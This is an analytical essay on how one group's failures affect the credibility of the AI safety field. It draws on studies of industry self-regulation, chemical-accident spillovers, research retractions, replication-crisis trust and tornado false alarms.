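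But a laboratory could also join, spend 2 on paperwork and skip the reruns. Suppose a cheat who is expelled loses the 10 gained from membership and suffers a further 15 in damage to its reputation. If the club catches cheats with probability *p*, cheating earns 8 − 25*p* on average. With no checks, every laboratory would cheat, because cheating earns 8 and honest membership earns even a well-organised laboratory only 4. The well-organised laboratories comply once the club catches more than 16 per cent of cheats, but the careless ones keep cheating until it catches more than 32 per cent.

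How much the aide can trust a claim depends on which laboratories join the club and whether they follow its rules. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful and their claims are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are careless and their claims are right 50 per cent of the time. Without a club, she expects a claim to be right 70 per cent of the time. If all the careful laboratories join and no others do, she can expect 90 per cent from members and 50 per cent from the rest. If every laboratory joins and the careless ones cheat, she can again expect only 70 per cent from any member.

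The club's own staff may not be the best people to check its members. Potoski and Prakash warn that a programme's sponsors can quietly lower its standards once its name is respected, because reputations change slowly. Evans and Guinnane's common auditor was similarly tempted to relax the standard for the group that found quality expensive.

A club can also fail if its audience doesn't reward members. Potoski and Prakash point out that people may leave it to others to reward good firms, or may punish firms for staying out without rewarding those that join. In the example, no laboratory would comply if membership were worth less than 6. A funder can easily make membership worth more by giving grants only to members, but a newspaper reader has little to offer a careful laboratory.

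A club can be useful to the aide even if it improves nobody's work, since she only needs to know that its members are better than non-members. Researchers who worry about the next blunder need the club to change how its members behave. That is hard to demonstrate because the firms that join green clubs, for example, may already have been the clean ones.

### A name that nobody owns

The words "AI safety" meet only one of the three conditions. Officials and funders can reward people who use them, but using them takes no money or effort, and nobody checks whether the work deserves the name. This invites careless groups to adopt it.

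Enforcing a standard would also require some agreement on what the name covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus and compares three answers. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field mainly to large-scale harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

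Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broadest of these. They argue that a definition should explain what the field's central projects have in common and help to reduce harm. In their view, the Catastrophic Conception explains this poorly, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that it learned from the text in its training data. They also think that either of the narrower definitions would give useful projects lower priority and keep some experts out of policy discussions, regardless of merit.

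This is a good case for not ranking research by its label. But it does not make the field a club, because the Safety Conception classifies projects by their aims, not by how well they are carried out. A sloppy study that aims to reduce harm belongs to the field as fully as a careful one. The broad definition also increases the number of people whose mistakes an official might hold against the whole field.

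Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work as two separate groups. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 44.6 per cent as purely about safety, 45.9 per cent as purely about ethics and 9.5 per cent as mixed, and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors of the same kind. The method probably exaggerates the divide, because it labels authors by their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Still, an institution that claimed to speak for both groups could draw on few people who have worked in both.

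Companies can also use the name "AI safety" for work that mainly makes AI more capable. Critics call this safetywashing, after greenwashing. The LessWrong post *Safetywashing* illustrates greenwashing with a two-acre butterfly preserve that Chevron maintains cheaply but spends many millions advertising. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes presenting capability advances as safety improvements among the forms of safetywashing.

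The same change can improve both safety and general capability. The paper *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether scores on tests meant to measure safety rise with general capability. If they do, a company can report progress on safety simply because it has trained a more capable model. The paper also describes "safety by association", in which people assume research is relevant to safety because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it. It recommends that anyone who proposes a safety test report how closely its scores track capability, and that developers claim safety has improved only when the improvement is larger than capability gains explain.

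This advice would work as an entry standard, since someone outside the company could check the correlation. Changing the name would achieve less. A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours "existential safety" for work on the largest risks, to clear up the confusion. But nobody would own that phrase either, so companies could adopt it as soon as it became valuable.

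The law can punish false claims even if no one owns the field's name. Potoski and Prakash note that the US Federal Trade Commission has issued guidelines on environmental claims since 1992. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. No court has yet tested the allegations. A suit like this might deter a company from lying to its customers, but it would do little to prevent a careless forecast or an exaggerated paper.

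### Groups that can turn people away

Smaller groups within the field do control their names. A laboratory chooses whom to employ, can dismiss them and can refuse to let them publish. But it may use this control to protect its image rather than to check that its research is sound. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff that reviewed drafts and commented mostly on how a paper would look, not whether it was rigorous. Another former researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would become faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. OpenAI's name on a paper therefore shows that the company was willing to publish it, which is weak evidence that the paper is right.

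Fellowships select people differently, based on how promising they look before they have done the work. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, matches people early in their careers with mentors. Its applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that admission is nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Afterwards the programme has little control over its former fellows, who can keep it on their CVs whatever they publish.

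Members of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems act as people intend, are chosen for their work, and a job in the field is not enough. New members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good material on LessWrong, the Forum's less selective parent site. Moderators can grant or withdraw the right to post, but a person who loses it can still publish on LessWrong or anywhere else.

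A conference accepts individual papers rather than their authors, so accepting one paper is no guarantee of the author's next. It can reject papers that break its rules. The machine-learning conference ICML, for instance, has forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

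Auditors come closest to the outside checks that an honest signal needs. Neely reports that Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its hardware, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. This is much better than a company's word about itself, but METR works there by agreement, under terms that Anthropic helped to set. It can penalise Anthropic only by publishing an unfavourable report, because there is no licence for it to revoke.

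A stronger industry body may follow. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in an essay, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to belong to that authority, so expulsion puts them out of business, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary body would keep its customers.

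Outsiders can also grade companies that never applied for membership, so no one has to recruit them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes an index by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. But graders without inside access have to rely largely on what companies choose to disclose.

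### The institute that expels a member

Suppose a researcher at a respected institute tells journalists that a new model tried to escape human control, although his experiment showed nothing of the kind. The institute investigates and expels him.

Expelling him may well restore the institute's standing with people who know it. Suppose the aide had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the institute enforces its standards. She expects an institute that enforces them to expel such a person 80 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't to do so 10 per cent of the time. After the expulsion, she is 89 per cent sure that the institute enforces its standards. If it had kept him, she would be only 18 per cent sure.

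But she cannot tell from the expulsion whether other institutes enforce their rules, and it means even less to someone who has never heard of this institute. A newspaper reader may remember only that an AI safety expert was wrong. The expelled researcher can also go on calling himself an AI safety expert, because the institute controls the use of its own name but not the field's.

So the institute's name is a club good, unlike the field's name. Potoski and Prakash describe the same problem in industry, where no association can exclude a firm from its industry's reputation, so some associations try to enrol every firm. They also describe "supraclubs" that certify other clubs, such as the ISEAL Alliance for social and environmental standards. An AI safety equivalent could help the aide recognise which institutes enforce their rules, though it would have no power over people who belong to none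 of them.

An institute may also prefer to do nothing. If few people have noticed the false claim, expelling its author would draw attention to it, and the institute would bear the burden of a correction that benefits everybody else. That is a reason to commit in advance to publishing such findings, before anyone knows whom they will concern.

### Insiders and critics

Clubs can also protect their existing members. An applicant who thinks the members' main assumptions are wrong will find it harder to earn the trust she needs from them. The magazine Transformer describes a field whose researchers, funders and companies share offices, friends and partners in a few cities, and warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told the magazine that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. Academics who study language complain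 that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods.

Exclusion also harms careful people who stay outside. In the earlier example, suppose only half of the careful laboratories join the club, because the others disagree with its members. The aide now expects a non-member's claim to be right 63 per cent of the time, down from 70 before the club existed, so the careful outsiders have lost credibility without making a mistake. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a related example, in which two papers report similar experiments but only the one framed around future catastrophes counts as safety research.

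Companies that write the rules also have a financial reason to keep others out. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine. But he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable and that cheaper models are catching up with theirs.

Open standards with outside audits would make it harder for insiders to exclude people who disagree with them. A club could admit anyone who publishes their data, lets outsiders rerun their experiments and reports how closely their safety scores correlate with capability. Researchers could meet these requirements just as easily whether or not they believe AI could cause human extinction. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative, an industry programme, has a review board of 18 independent experts to stop insiders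 from changing the rules to suit themselves. The International Organization for Standardization requires approval from two-thirds of the members who worked on a standard and three-quarters of all members who vote.

Even so, environmental groups kept attacking the forestry programme after it tightened its standards. Audits also cost money, so some firms follow a green club's rules without seeking a certificate. A critic who works alone would face a similar problem unless a funder paid for the audit and had no say in its result.

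## What happens to others when one firm or scientist fails

Accidents at member firms seem to have done less harm to other chemical companies once the American industry had set up Responsible Care, its environmental and safety programme. Barnett and King found this by using share prices after accidents to measure how much one firm's failure cost the others. The programme had this apparent effect even though it was weak. During its first decade, members monitored themselves and the programme expelled nobody, so an outsider could learn little from a firm's membership.

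### Bhopal and the rest of the industry

On 3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies suffered as well, even though the plant was known to be Union Carbide's. Barnett and King quote a trade magazine which reported that insurers were ready to associate any chemical business with Bhopal, even one that posed no danger to the public.

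In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett called this kind of shared fate a "reputation commons". Firms can also share a fate because somebody finds it easier to treat them alike. Barnett and King give the example of Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The government couldn't tell which companies had filled the dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee. A law passed after one AI laboratory's blunder could likewise burden laboratories whose work legislators still trust. Better evidence about those laboratories might do little to prevent this harm.

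To measure how one firm's accident harms other firms, Barnett and King searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They left out accidents that hurt nobody, accidents that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal, which was too extreme to compare with the rest, leaving 92 accidents. They tracked the shares of 735 firms with chemical operations for five days after each accident, and compared each share's movement with what its usual relationship to the stock market predicted. For example, if a share that normally moves in step with the market falls by 1 per cent while the market rises by 1 per cent, it has done about 2 per cent worse than expected.

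The average accident injured three or four employees and cost the firm responsible about 1.4 per cent of its share value. If an employee died, the firm lost another 2.6 per cent. Firms in the same line of business lost much less, and the amount varied by period.

| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3 per cent |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1 per cent |
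| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

For a company worth $1 billion, an accident at another company's plant would mean a loss of $11 million, or 1.1 per cent. Firms in the same line of business also did 0.9 percentage points worse than other chemical companies, or 0.6 points once Barnett and King allowed for differences between industries.

Earlier research that Barnett and King review suggests that an accident at one firm often harms its rivals more than they gain by picking up its customers. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty rivals fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them.

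### What Responsible Care changed

The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership from 1990. Member companies gave thousands of plant tours and told local officials about the hazards. Large firms also helped small ones respond to emergencies.

Barnett and King found that, before the programme, an accident at an association member did about 0.8 percentage points more harm to other firms than an accident at a non-member. This extra harm disappeared after the programme began. Once they accounted for that change, they found no significant sign that the programme had helped the industry in any other way.

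However, when another company's plant exploded, the shares of Responsible Care members did no better than those of non-members. If membership had been a reliable signal of quality, investors should have treated members as the safer firms. Instead, the program benefited the whole industry, including firms that had never joined.

There is also no evidence that the programme made its members cleaner. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises research by Lenox and King, which found that members cut their toxic emissions no faster than comparable non-members, and possibly more slowly. Dirtier firms were generally more likely to join, although a few large, cleaner firms did too. This evidence concerns pollution, though, and a company could prevent explosions without reducing its everyday emissions.

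Barnett and King suggest that disclosure, rather than better conduct, may explain the smaller spillovers. Suppose a town official doesn't know whether plants like the local one have a 2 or a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. He thinks the two equally likely, so his estimate is 6 per cent. If such a plant then explodes in another state, the higher figure becomes five times as likely as the lower one, and his estimate rises to 8.7 per cent. But if the industry had already shown him reliable records that put the chance at 6 per cent, one explosion would give him no reason to change his estimate, even though the local plant would be no safer.

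This explanation fits a harm that works through beliefs, rather than the physical depletion that Barnett and King rule out for industries. In a fishery, a captain who announces his catch in advance still leaves fewer fish for everyone else. An AI safety group could warn officials in advance by publishing how often its preliminary results fail to hold up. Officials would then learn less about other groups from any single failure, although they might think less of that group from the start if the rate was high.

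Reassurance can also be undeserved. In Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King worries that regulators and the public may give such programmes "undue credence". If plant tours only improved the image of dangerous factories, they reduced investors' losses after accidents without making the neighbours any safer. A field that learned to calm officials after each mistake, without making fewer mistakes, would protect its members but leave officials worse off.

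### How much the share prices can show

Barnett and King's model explains only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in share prices. This isn't surprising, because prices respond to far more than accidents, and it doesn't by itself undermine the results. Barnett and King don't claim that such small share-price losses led companies to create Responsible Care. Managers may have worried more about another disaster like Bhopal.

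A more serious weakness is the small number of accidents. The analysis uses 30,751 price changes, but they come from only 92 accidents, and many firms' shares react together to the same news. Only about 4 per cent of the price changes date from before Bhopal, which is roughly what three or four accidents would produce. The finding that spillovers rose after Bhopal therefore depends on a comparison with very little earlier data.

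Other things also changed around 1989. Chemical plants had begun reporting their toxic emissions to the government in 1987, so people could learn about them without the industry's help. Memories of Bhopal may also have faded, though Barnett and King found no significant effect of the time since the disaster. Their comparison of members and non-members is better evidence than the change over time, because it held up when they allowed for differences between years. They didn't measure how much companies told the public, so disclosure remains a plausible but untested explanation.

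Smaller spillovers in share prices also don't prove that an industry's reputation has been restored. Share prices move when investors learn something new, so if investors already thought the worst of chemical companies, another accident would barely affect prices. The spillover would then look negligible even though the industry's reputation was terrible. Investors' low expectations can't easily explain, however, why accidents at members and non-members came to have different effects.

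### Honest papers near a retracted one

Harm to researchers can be measured by citations instead of share prices, since others may stop citing their work if a related finding turns out to be false. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examines 1,104 biomedical papers retracted by 2009. It uses subject keywords to find earlier papers on the same topics, excluding any that shared an author with the retracted paper, and compares each with the papers printed immediately before and after it in the same journal.

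The retracted papers lost 69 per cent of their citations relative to similar papers. The related papers, whose authors had no part in the retracted work, lost about 6 per cent. Each retraction that left the results unusable had about sixty related papers on average, and together they lost about 75 citations in the following years.

The loss depended heavily on why the paper was retracted and how the related papers were connected to it.

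| Kind of case | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| The retracted results may still be valid (as with duplicate publication) | No significant change |
| Honest mistake that invalidated the results | No decline on average |
| Deliberate deception that invalidated the results | Down 7.8 per cent |
| Related paper had cited the retracted one | Down 14.8 per cent |
| Retracted paper had cited the related one | Up 6.1 per cent |

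The last two rows cover all retractions that left the results unusable, whether through fraud or error. The rise in the last row may have occurred because researchers who stayed in the field went back to the older work that the false paper had used.

Fewer people entered the affected fields. The number of new papers fell by about 27 per cent compared with similar fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell by about 74 per cent. The funding figure probably exaggerates the change in funders' decisions, because Azoulay and colleagues counted a grant only if it led to a paper in the field within three years. A drop in papers therefore reduces the number of grants counted, even if the funder has changed nothing.

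A researcher who learns that a celebrated result was false may reasonably conclude that the whole line of work is less promising. But researchers may also avoid a sound subject because they fear what colleagues will think. After the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang's claims about cloned human embryos were discredited, some researchers left the field. A Harvard team later showed that some of his lesser claims contained useful insights.

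Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing citations from universities with citations from companies. They assumed that company scientists care less about academic standing and would keep using a promising line of work. Both groups abandoned the retracted papers to the same extent. University researchers also cited the related papers about 5 per cent less, while company researchers hardly changed how often they cited them. This suggests that academics avoid related work partly because they fear guilt by association, although company scientists may depend on different kinds of research.

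The difference between fraud and honest error supports the same conclusion but has another possible explanation. One proven fraud may be a reason to suspect undiscovered fraud in related work, whereas a contaminated sample in one laboratory need not affect another. In AI safety, a fabricated experiment might therefore harm more people than an honest coding error, even if both papers reached the same wrong conclusion.

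*A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016), however, found that retracted papers and their authors lost citations but that innocent co-authors, related papers and the authors' institutions did not. It identified related papers by citation links instead of keywords. If it grouped papers that cited the retracted work with papers that the retracted work had cited, losses and gains like those in the table could have partly cancelled out. An average effect of 6 per cent is also easy to miss without a very large sample.

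A retraction may sometimes harm co-authors. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) found that people who had signed a paper retracted for fraud received fewer citations to their later work, though this result was only marginally significant, while those whose paper was retracted for error received more. *The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found that citations to a scientist's earlier papers fell by an average of 10 per cent after a retraction. Unconnected scientists working on the same subject lost less, as one would expect if readers use whatever connection they can see.

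### Failed replications and trust in psychology

Citations come from specialists, who can often examine a paper for themselves, but most members of the public can't. Psychologists have tested how the public reacts to bad news about a whole field. In the 2010s, researchers repeated many published psychology experiments and often failed to reproduce the results. *No Replication, no Trust?* (Wingen, Berkessel and Englich, 2020) tested how this "replication crisis" affected public trust. Participants who read that only 39 of 100 studies had replicated trusted psychologists much less than those who read that 83 per cent had. Anvari and Lakens (2018), whose experiment Mede describes, also found that people trusted past research less after learning about the failures.

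The participants learned about a sample of the field's work, so they had good reason to expect less of the next psychology study, whoever wrote it. The result therefore doesn't show harm spreading from one psychologist to another. An experiment on spillovers would have to describe one laboratory's failure and then ask people about a different laboratory.

Wingen and colleagues tested three ways for a field to win back trust, which they list in a conference abstract, *Public Trust in Psychology in Light of the Replication Crisis* (2019). In one experiment, they told participants about open science practices, such as sharing data and announcing a study's methods in advance. In another, they explained that failed replications might be due to hidden differences between the original study and its repetition. In a third, they reported that replication rates had improved. None of these restored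 trust. Anvari and Lakens also found that a short account of reforms didn't help.

Methner, Dahme and Menzel (2023), in *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science*, suspected that these messages were too brief. The one in Anvari and Lakens's experiment was 160 words long. Methner and colleagues showed 390 people an animated video about the crisis and its causes. For about half, the video continued for another three and a half minutes and explained how psychologists, journals and funders had changed their practices.

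| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Crisis only | Crisis and reforms |
|---|---|---|
| In researchers | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| In current findings | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| In past findings | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The longer video raised trust in researchers by about a quarter of a standard deviation, slightly less than the smallest effect that Methner and colleagues had decided would matter, although their data don't rule out a larger one. With about 95 people in each group, Wingen and colleagues would have detected an effect of this size less than half the time. Anvari and Lakens had about 280 people in each group and would probably have detected it, so the length and content of their message more likely explain their result.

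Even the successful experiment doesn't show that trust returned to its earlier level, because both groups learned about the crisis and there was no comparison group that hadn't. Before the experiment, 88 per cent of the participants had never heard of the crisis. A field that publicised its reforms would have to tell many people for the first time that it had needed them.

Individual researchers may recover trust more easily than a whole field. Methner and colleagues cite several experiments in which scientists who corrected their own mistakes gained trust. The public can credit a correction to one person, but to trust that a field has reformed, people have to believe that thousands of strangers have changed their habits.

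### How the two models' predictions fare

The depletion and inference models differ on whether good work harms others, who suffers from a failure, who benefits when the culprit is named, and what restores credibility.

| | Chemical accidents | Retractions | Replication failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | Rivals mostly lost | Related papers lost, but older papers that the retracted one had cited gained | People trusted psychologists more after reading of successes than of failures |
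| **Reach** | Firms in the same line of business did worst | The most closely related papers lost most | Not tested |
| **Attribution** | Others lost although the culprit was known | Others lost although the authors were known | Not tested |
| **Recovery** | Not measured beyond five days | None in ten years | A long account of reforms helped a little, but short ones did not |

The evidence on *sign* only weakly favours inference over depletion. None of these studies measured how a firm's or scientist's ordinary, competent work affects other people's credibility, so they can't rule out that accurate claims use some of it up. But honest mistakes did no measurable harm to related papers, which is hard to explain if every error uses up some of the field's credibility. The gains for older papers also show that a failure can help some of the people nearby.

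Inference better explains how far the harm spread. The harm was greatest for firms in the same line of business and for papers closest in subject to the retracted one. It was also concentrated in papers published within three years of the retraction. However, the retraction study could detect only differences between related papers and the papers printed next to them. If one fraud made readers slightly less willing to trust all biomedical research, both groups would lose citations and the comparison would miss it. An entire science could therefore suffer a small loss of credibility in addition to the larger local one.

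Naming the culprit did not protect everyone else. Both depletion and inference can explain this. If observers are making inferences, naming the culprit protects only those they consider different from it. Investors knew that Union Carbide had run the plant at Bhopal, but they could still worry that other companies' plants had similar faults.

The results on recovery are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that credibility is a resource that regrows when people use it less. After a retraction, the affected fields published about a quarter fewer papers than similar ones, yet citations to the related work continued to fall behind. The lower output may have done harm, because it left fewer chances to show that the subject was sound. In Methner and colleagues' experiment, the same account of reforms raised trust in current findings and lowered trust in past ones. A single stock of credibility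 could not rise and fall at once, but someone who learns that a field has fixed its methods has reason to believe its new studies more and its old ones less.

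## False alarms, scandals and radical allies in AI safety

Psychologists lost public trust over failed studies, and AI safety researchers could lose it over failed warnings. They give a lot of warnings, and a warning can fail simply because nothing happens. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that the field had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing AI systems that didn't end the world, and people were starting to discount the predictions. If he was right, a failed warning makes people less likely to believe anyone in the field, including researchers who never gave it.

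### Who cried wolf

The boy who cried wolf was lying, but Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, points out that people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who worries openly about something that turns out fine. Honest warnings usually concern terrible but unlikely events, so most of those events should not happen even if the person giving the warning judges the odds perfectly. She fears that people who see real dangers keep quiet because they think they will get only one chance to raise the alarm.

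One writer in the field looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false. The critics whose accusations the writer collected hadn't cited any, and a public request on Twitter turned up none that was both specific and plainly wrong. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist. Some of the alarms people remember were about other risks, as when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 over worries about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043.

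The search did find conduct that could make the field look foolish. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society proposed strict duties for developers of models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The threshold was 10²³ computing operations in training, which models already in public use had passed. As the writer points out, a proposal to regulate is not a prediction of disaster, but an official who remembers the proposal and sees those models doing no great harm may not care about the distinction.

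A forecaster who refuses to give dates avoids this kind of embarrassment but also gives up any credit for good timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects catastrophe, so nobody can prove him wrong when a particular date passes.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong, and many people now remember the "Y2K bug" as a panic over nothing. A field that prevented an AI disaster could lose credibility in the same way.

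### How many false alarms a wolf is worth

Grace defends frequent warnings by weighing the effort of answering alarms against the loss they can prevent. Suppose losing the flock is 100 times as bad for a village as turning out for an alarm. If 99 alarms are false and the hundredth is real, villagers who answer all 100 save the flock and break even. With fewer false alarms, they come out ahead.

This assumes that everyone still comes the hundredth time. Suppose instead that each false alarm makes the villagers 5 per cent less likely to respond to the next one. After *n* false alarms the chance that they respond is 0.95ⁿ. Since villagers who stay in bed don't pay the cost of turning out, the false alarms cost them on average

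(1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05,

and the real alarm then gains them 99 × 0.95ⁿ, which is the flock minus the cost of turning out, multiplied by the chance that they come. The gain exceeds the cost only up to 34 false alarms. Other rates of decline give other limits.

| Fall in response after each false alarm | Most false alarms that one real wolf can justify |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| 1 per cent | 68 |
| 5 per cent | 34 |
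| 10 per cent | 22 |
| 20 per cent | 13 |

These limits are generous, because they mark only the point at which the village would have done better with no alarms. After 34 false alarms at the 5 per cent rate, the villagers would respond to a real wolf only 17 per cent of the time.

A reader of Grace's argument raised the further difficulty that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different amounts at stake. If the flock is worth 100 to him but only 10 to them, the neighbours stop breaking even after nine false alarms. He would want to go on shouting long after they had good reason to ignore him. Likewise, a researcher who thinks that human survival is at stake will accept far more false alarms than an official who has to justify every delayed product to voters.

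In the table, every false alarm reduces belief by the same proportion, but a sensible listener would also consider what the warning claimed. Suppose the legislative aide hears a forecaster give a series of warnings, each with a stated probability of 10 per cent. She thinks he is equally likely to be accurate, so that a tenth of his warnings will come true, or alarmist, so that only one in a hundred will. A failed warning is weak evidence against him, because it was likely either way (90 per cent if he is accurate, 99 per cent if he is alarmist). Her belief that he is accurate falls from 50 per cent to about 48 after the first failure and to 28 after ten. One success offsets 24 failures, so if the eleventh warning comes true, her belief rises to 79 per cent.

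If he had said he was 90 per cent sure and nothing had happened, her belief would have fallen from 50 per cent to 9 at once. That one overconfident warning would have done as much damage as about 24 modest ones. This supports Grace's proposal that people keep long records of predictions and score them, instead of denouncing whoever gave the last warning. But a prediction can be scored only once its date has passed, and the aide would have to wait nine years to check a claim about 2035.

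*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019), a game-theoretic model of evacuation orders, finds two other remedies. In the model, people go back to obeying orders if they know the authority can detect threats more clearly. Making an order more burdensome to issue can have the same effect.

### What false alarms do to listeners

The best real-world measurements of false alarms come from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injured between 14 and 32 per cent more, other things being equal. They also concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms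 to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Extra warnings therefore already seemed to do as much harm as good at about three false alarms for each correct warning, far below a ratio of 99 to one.

However, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned residents soon after severe storms and compared what they had done with the false-alarm rate in their county over about three years. People in counties with higher rates were less likely to protect themselves. The estimate implies that a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 per cent.

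Yet the residents had little idea how often warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half of all warnings were false in most places. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the actual rate did not predict the perceived one. The result is therefore hard to explain as a loss of belief, since people can hardly blame forecasters for false alarms they haven't noticed. Residents may have become less responsive without being able to say why, or the counties may have differed in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

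A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, they guessed that 39 per cent of tornado warnings were false, while the actual figure in their counties was about 87 per cent. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

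That last result probably doesn't mean that false alarms make people careful, since someone who takes shelter at every warning has more occasions to notice that no tornado came. It is also less surprising that the actual rate showed no effect, because rates were so uniformly high across the region. For about 30 per cent of the respondents, every warning in their county over five years had been false, which left few people who had received accurate warnings to compare them with.

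The respondents' feelings after a false alarm fit the fable poorly. They reported much more relief and gratitude than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58 per cent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, though 44 per cent said they would be more critical. These answers concern hypothetical behaviour and may be skewed, because people like to describe themselves as prudent.

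Other studies don't settle the matter. PreventionWeb credits a University of Washington experiment with the first evidence that false alarms make people less willing to follow weather warnings, but Lim and colleagues report from the same research that lowering the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance. Both findings could be true if the effect is small. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies of workplace alarms in which operators who heard frequent false alarms trusted the system less and responded more slowly. Simulator studies of collision warnings in cars have produced conflicting results, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* *Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls the existence of the cry-wolf effect "still debatable".

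Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others which found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, lowered trust in the Weather Service. A researcher who stays silent about a danger to protect the field's credibility therefore also puts that credibility at risk.

Hardly any of this research tests whether *accurate* alarms use up a listener's response, as the depletion model predicts. The clearest evidence comes from *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, in which Western Australian magpies heard eight recorded alarm calls. When there was no snake, the share of time they spent on the lookout fell from 59 per cent after the first call to 9 per cent after the eighth. When there was a snake, it fell from 72 per cent to 56, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The number of calls was the same, so the steeper decline came from the alarms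 being false. Officials may not respond as magpies do, but the same comparison could be made with people.

Unlike warnings about AI, tornado warnings all come from one agency, so a resident who loses faith in that agency is judging it by its own record. In AI safety, the aide may hold one group's false alarm against another group, which none of these studies measured. The two cases also differ in how people learn that an alarm was false. A resident knows within the hour whether the tornado came, though the Weather Service doesn't announce or explain its false alarms. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism.

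### A donor's fraud

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. Much of AI safety's early money and talent came through that movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the two as so entangled that the public can hardly tell them apart. What happened at FTX has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so any credibility AI safety lost over it would have been lost purely by association.

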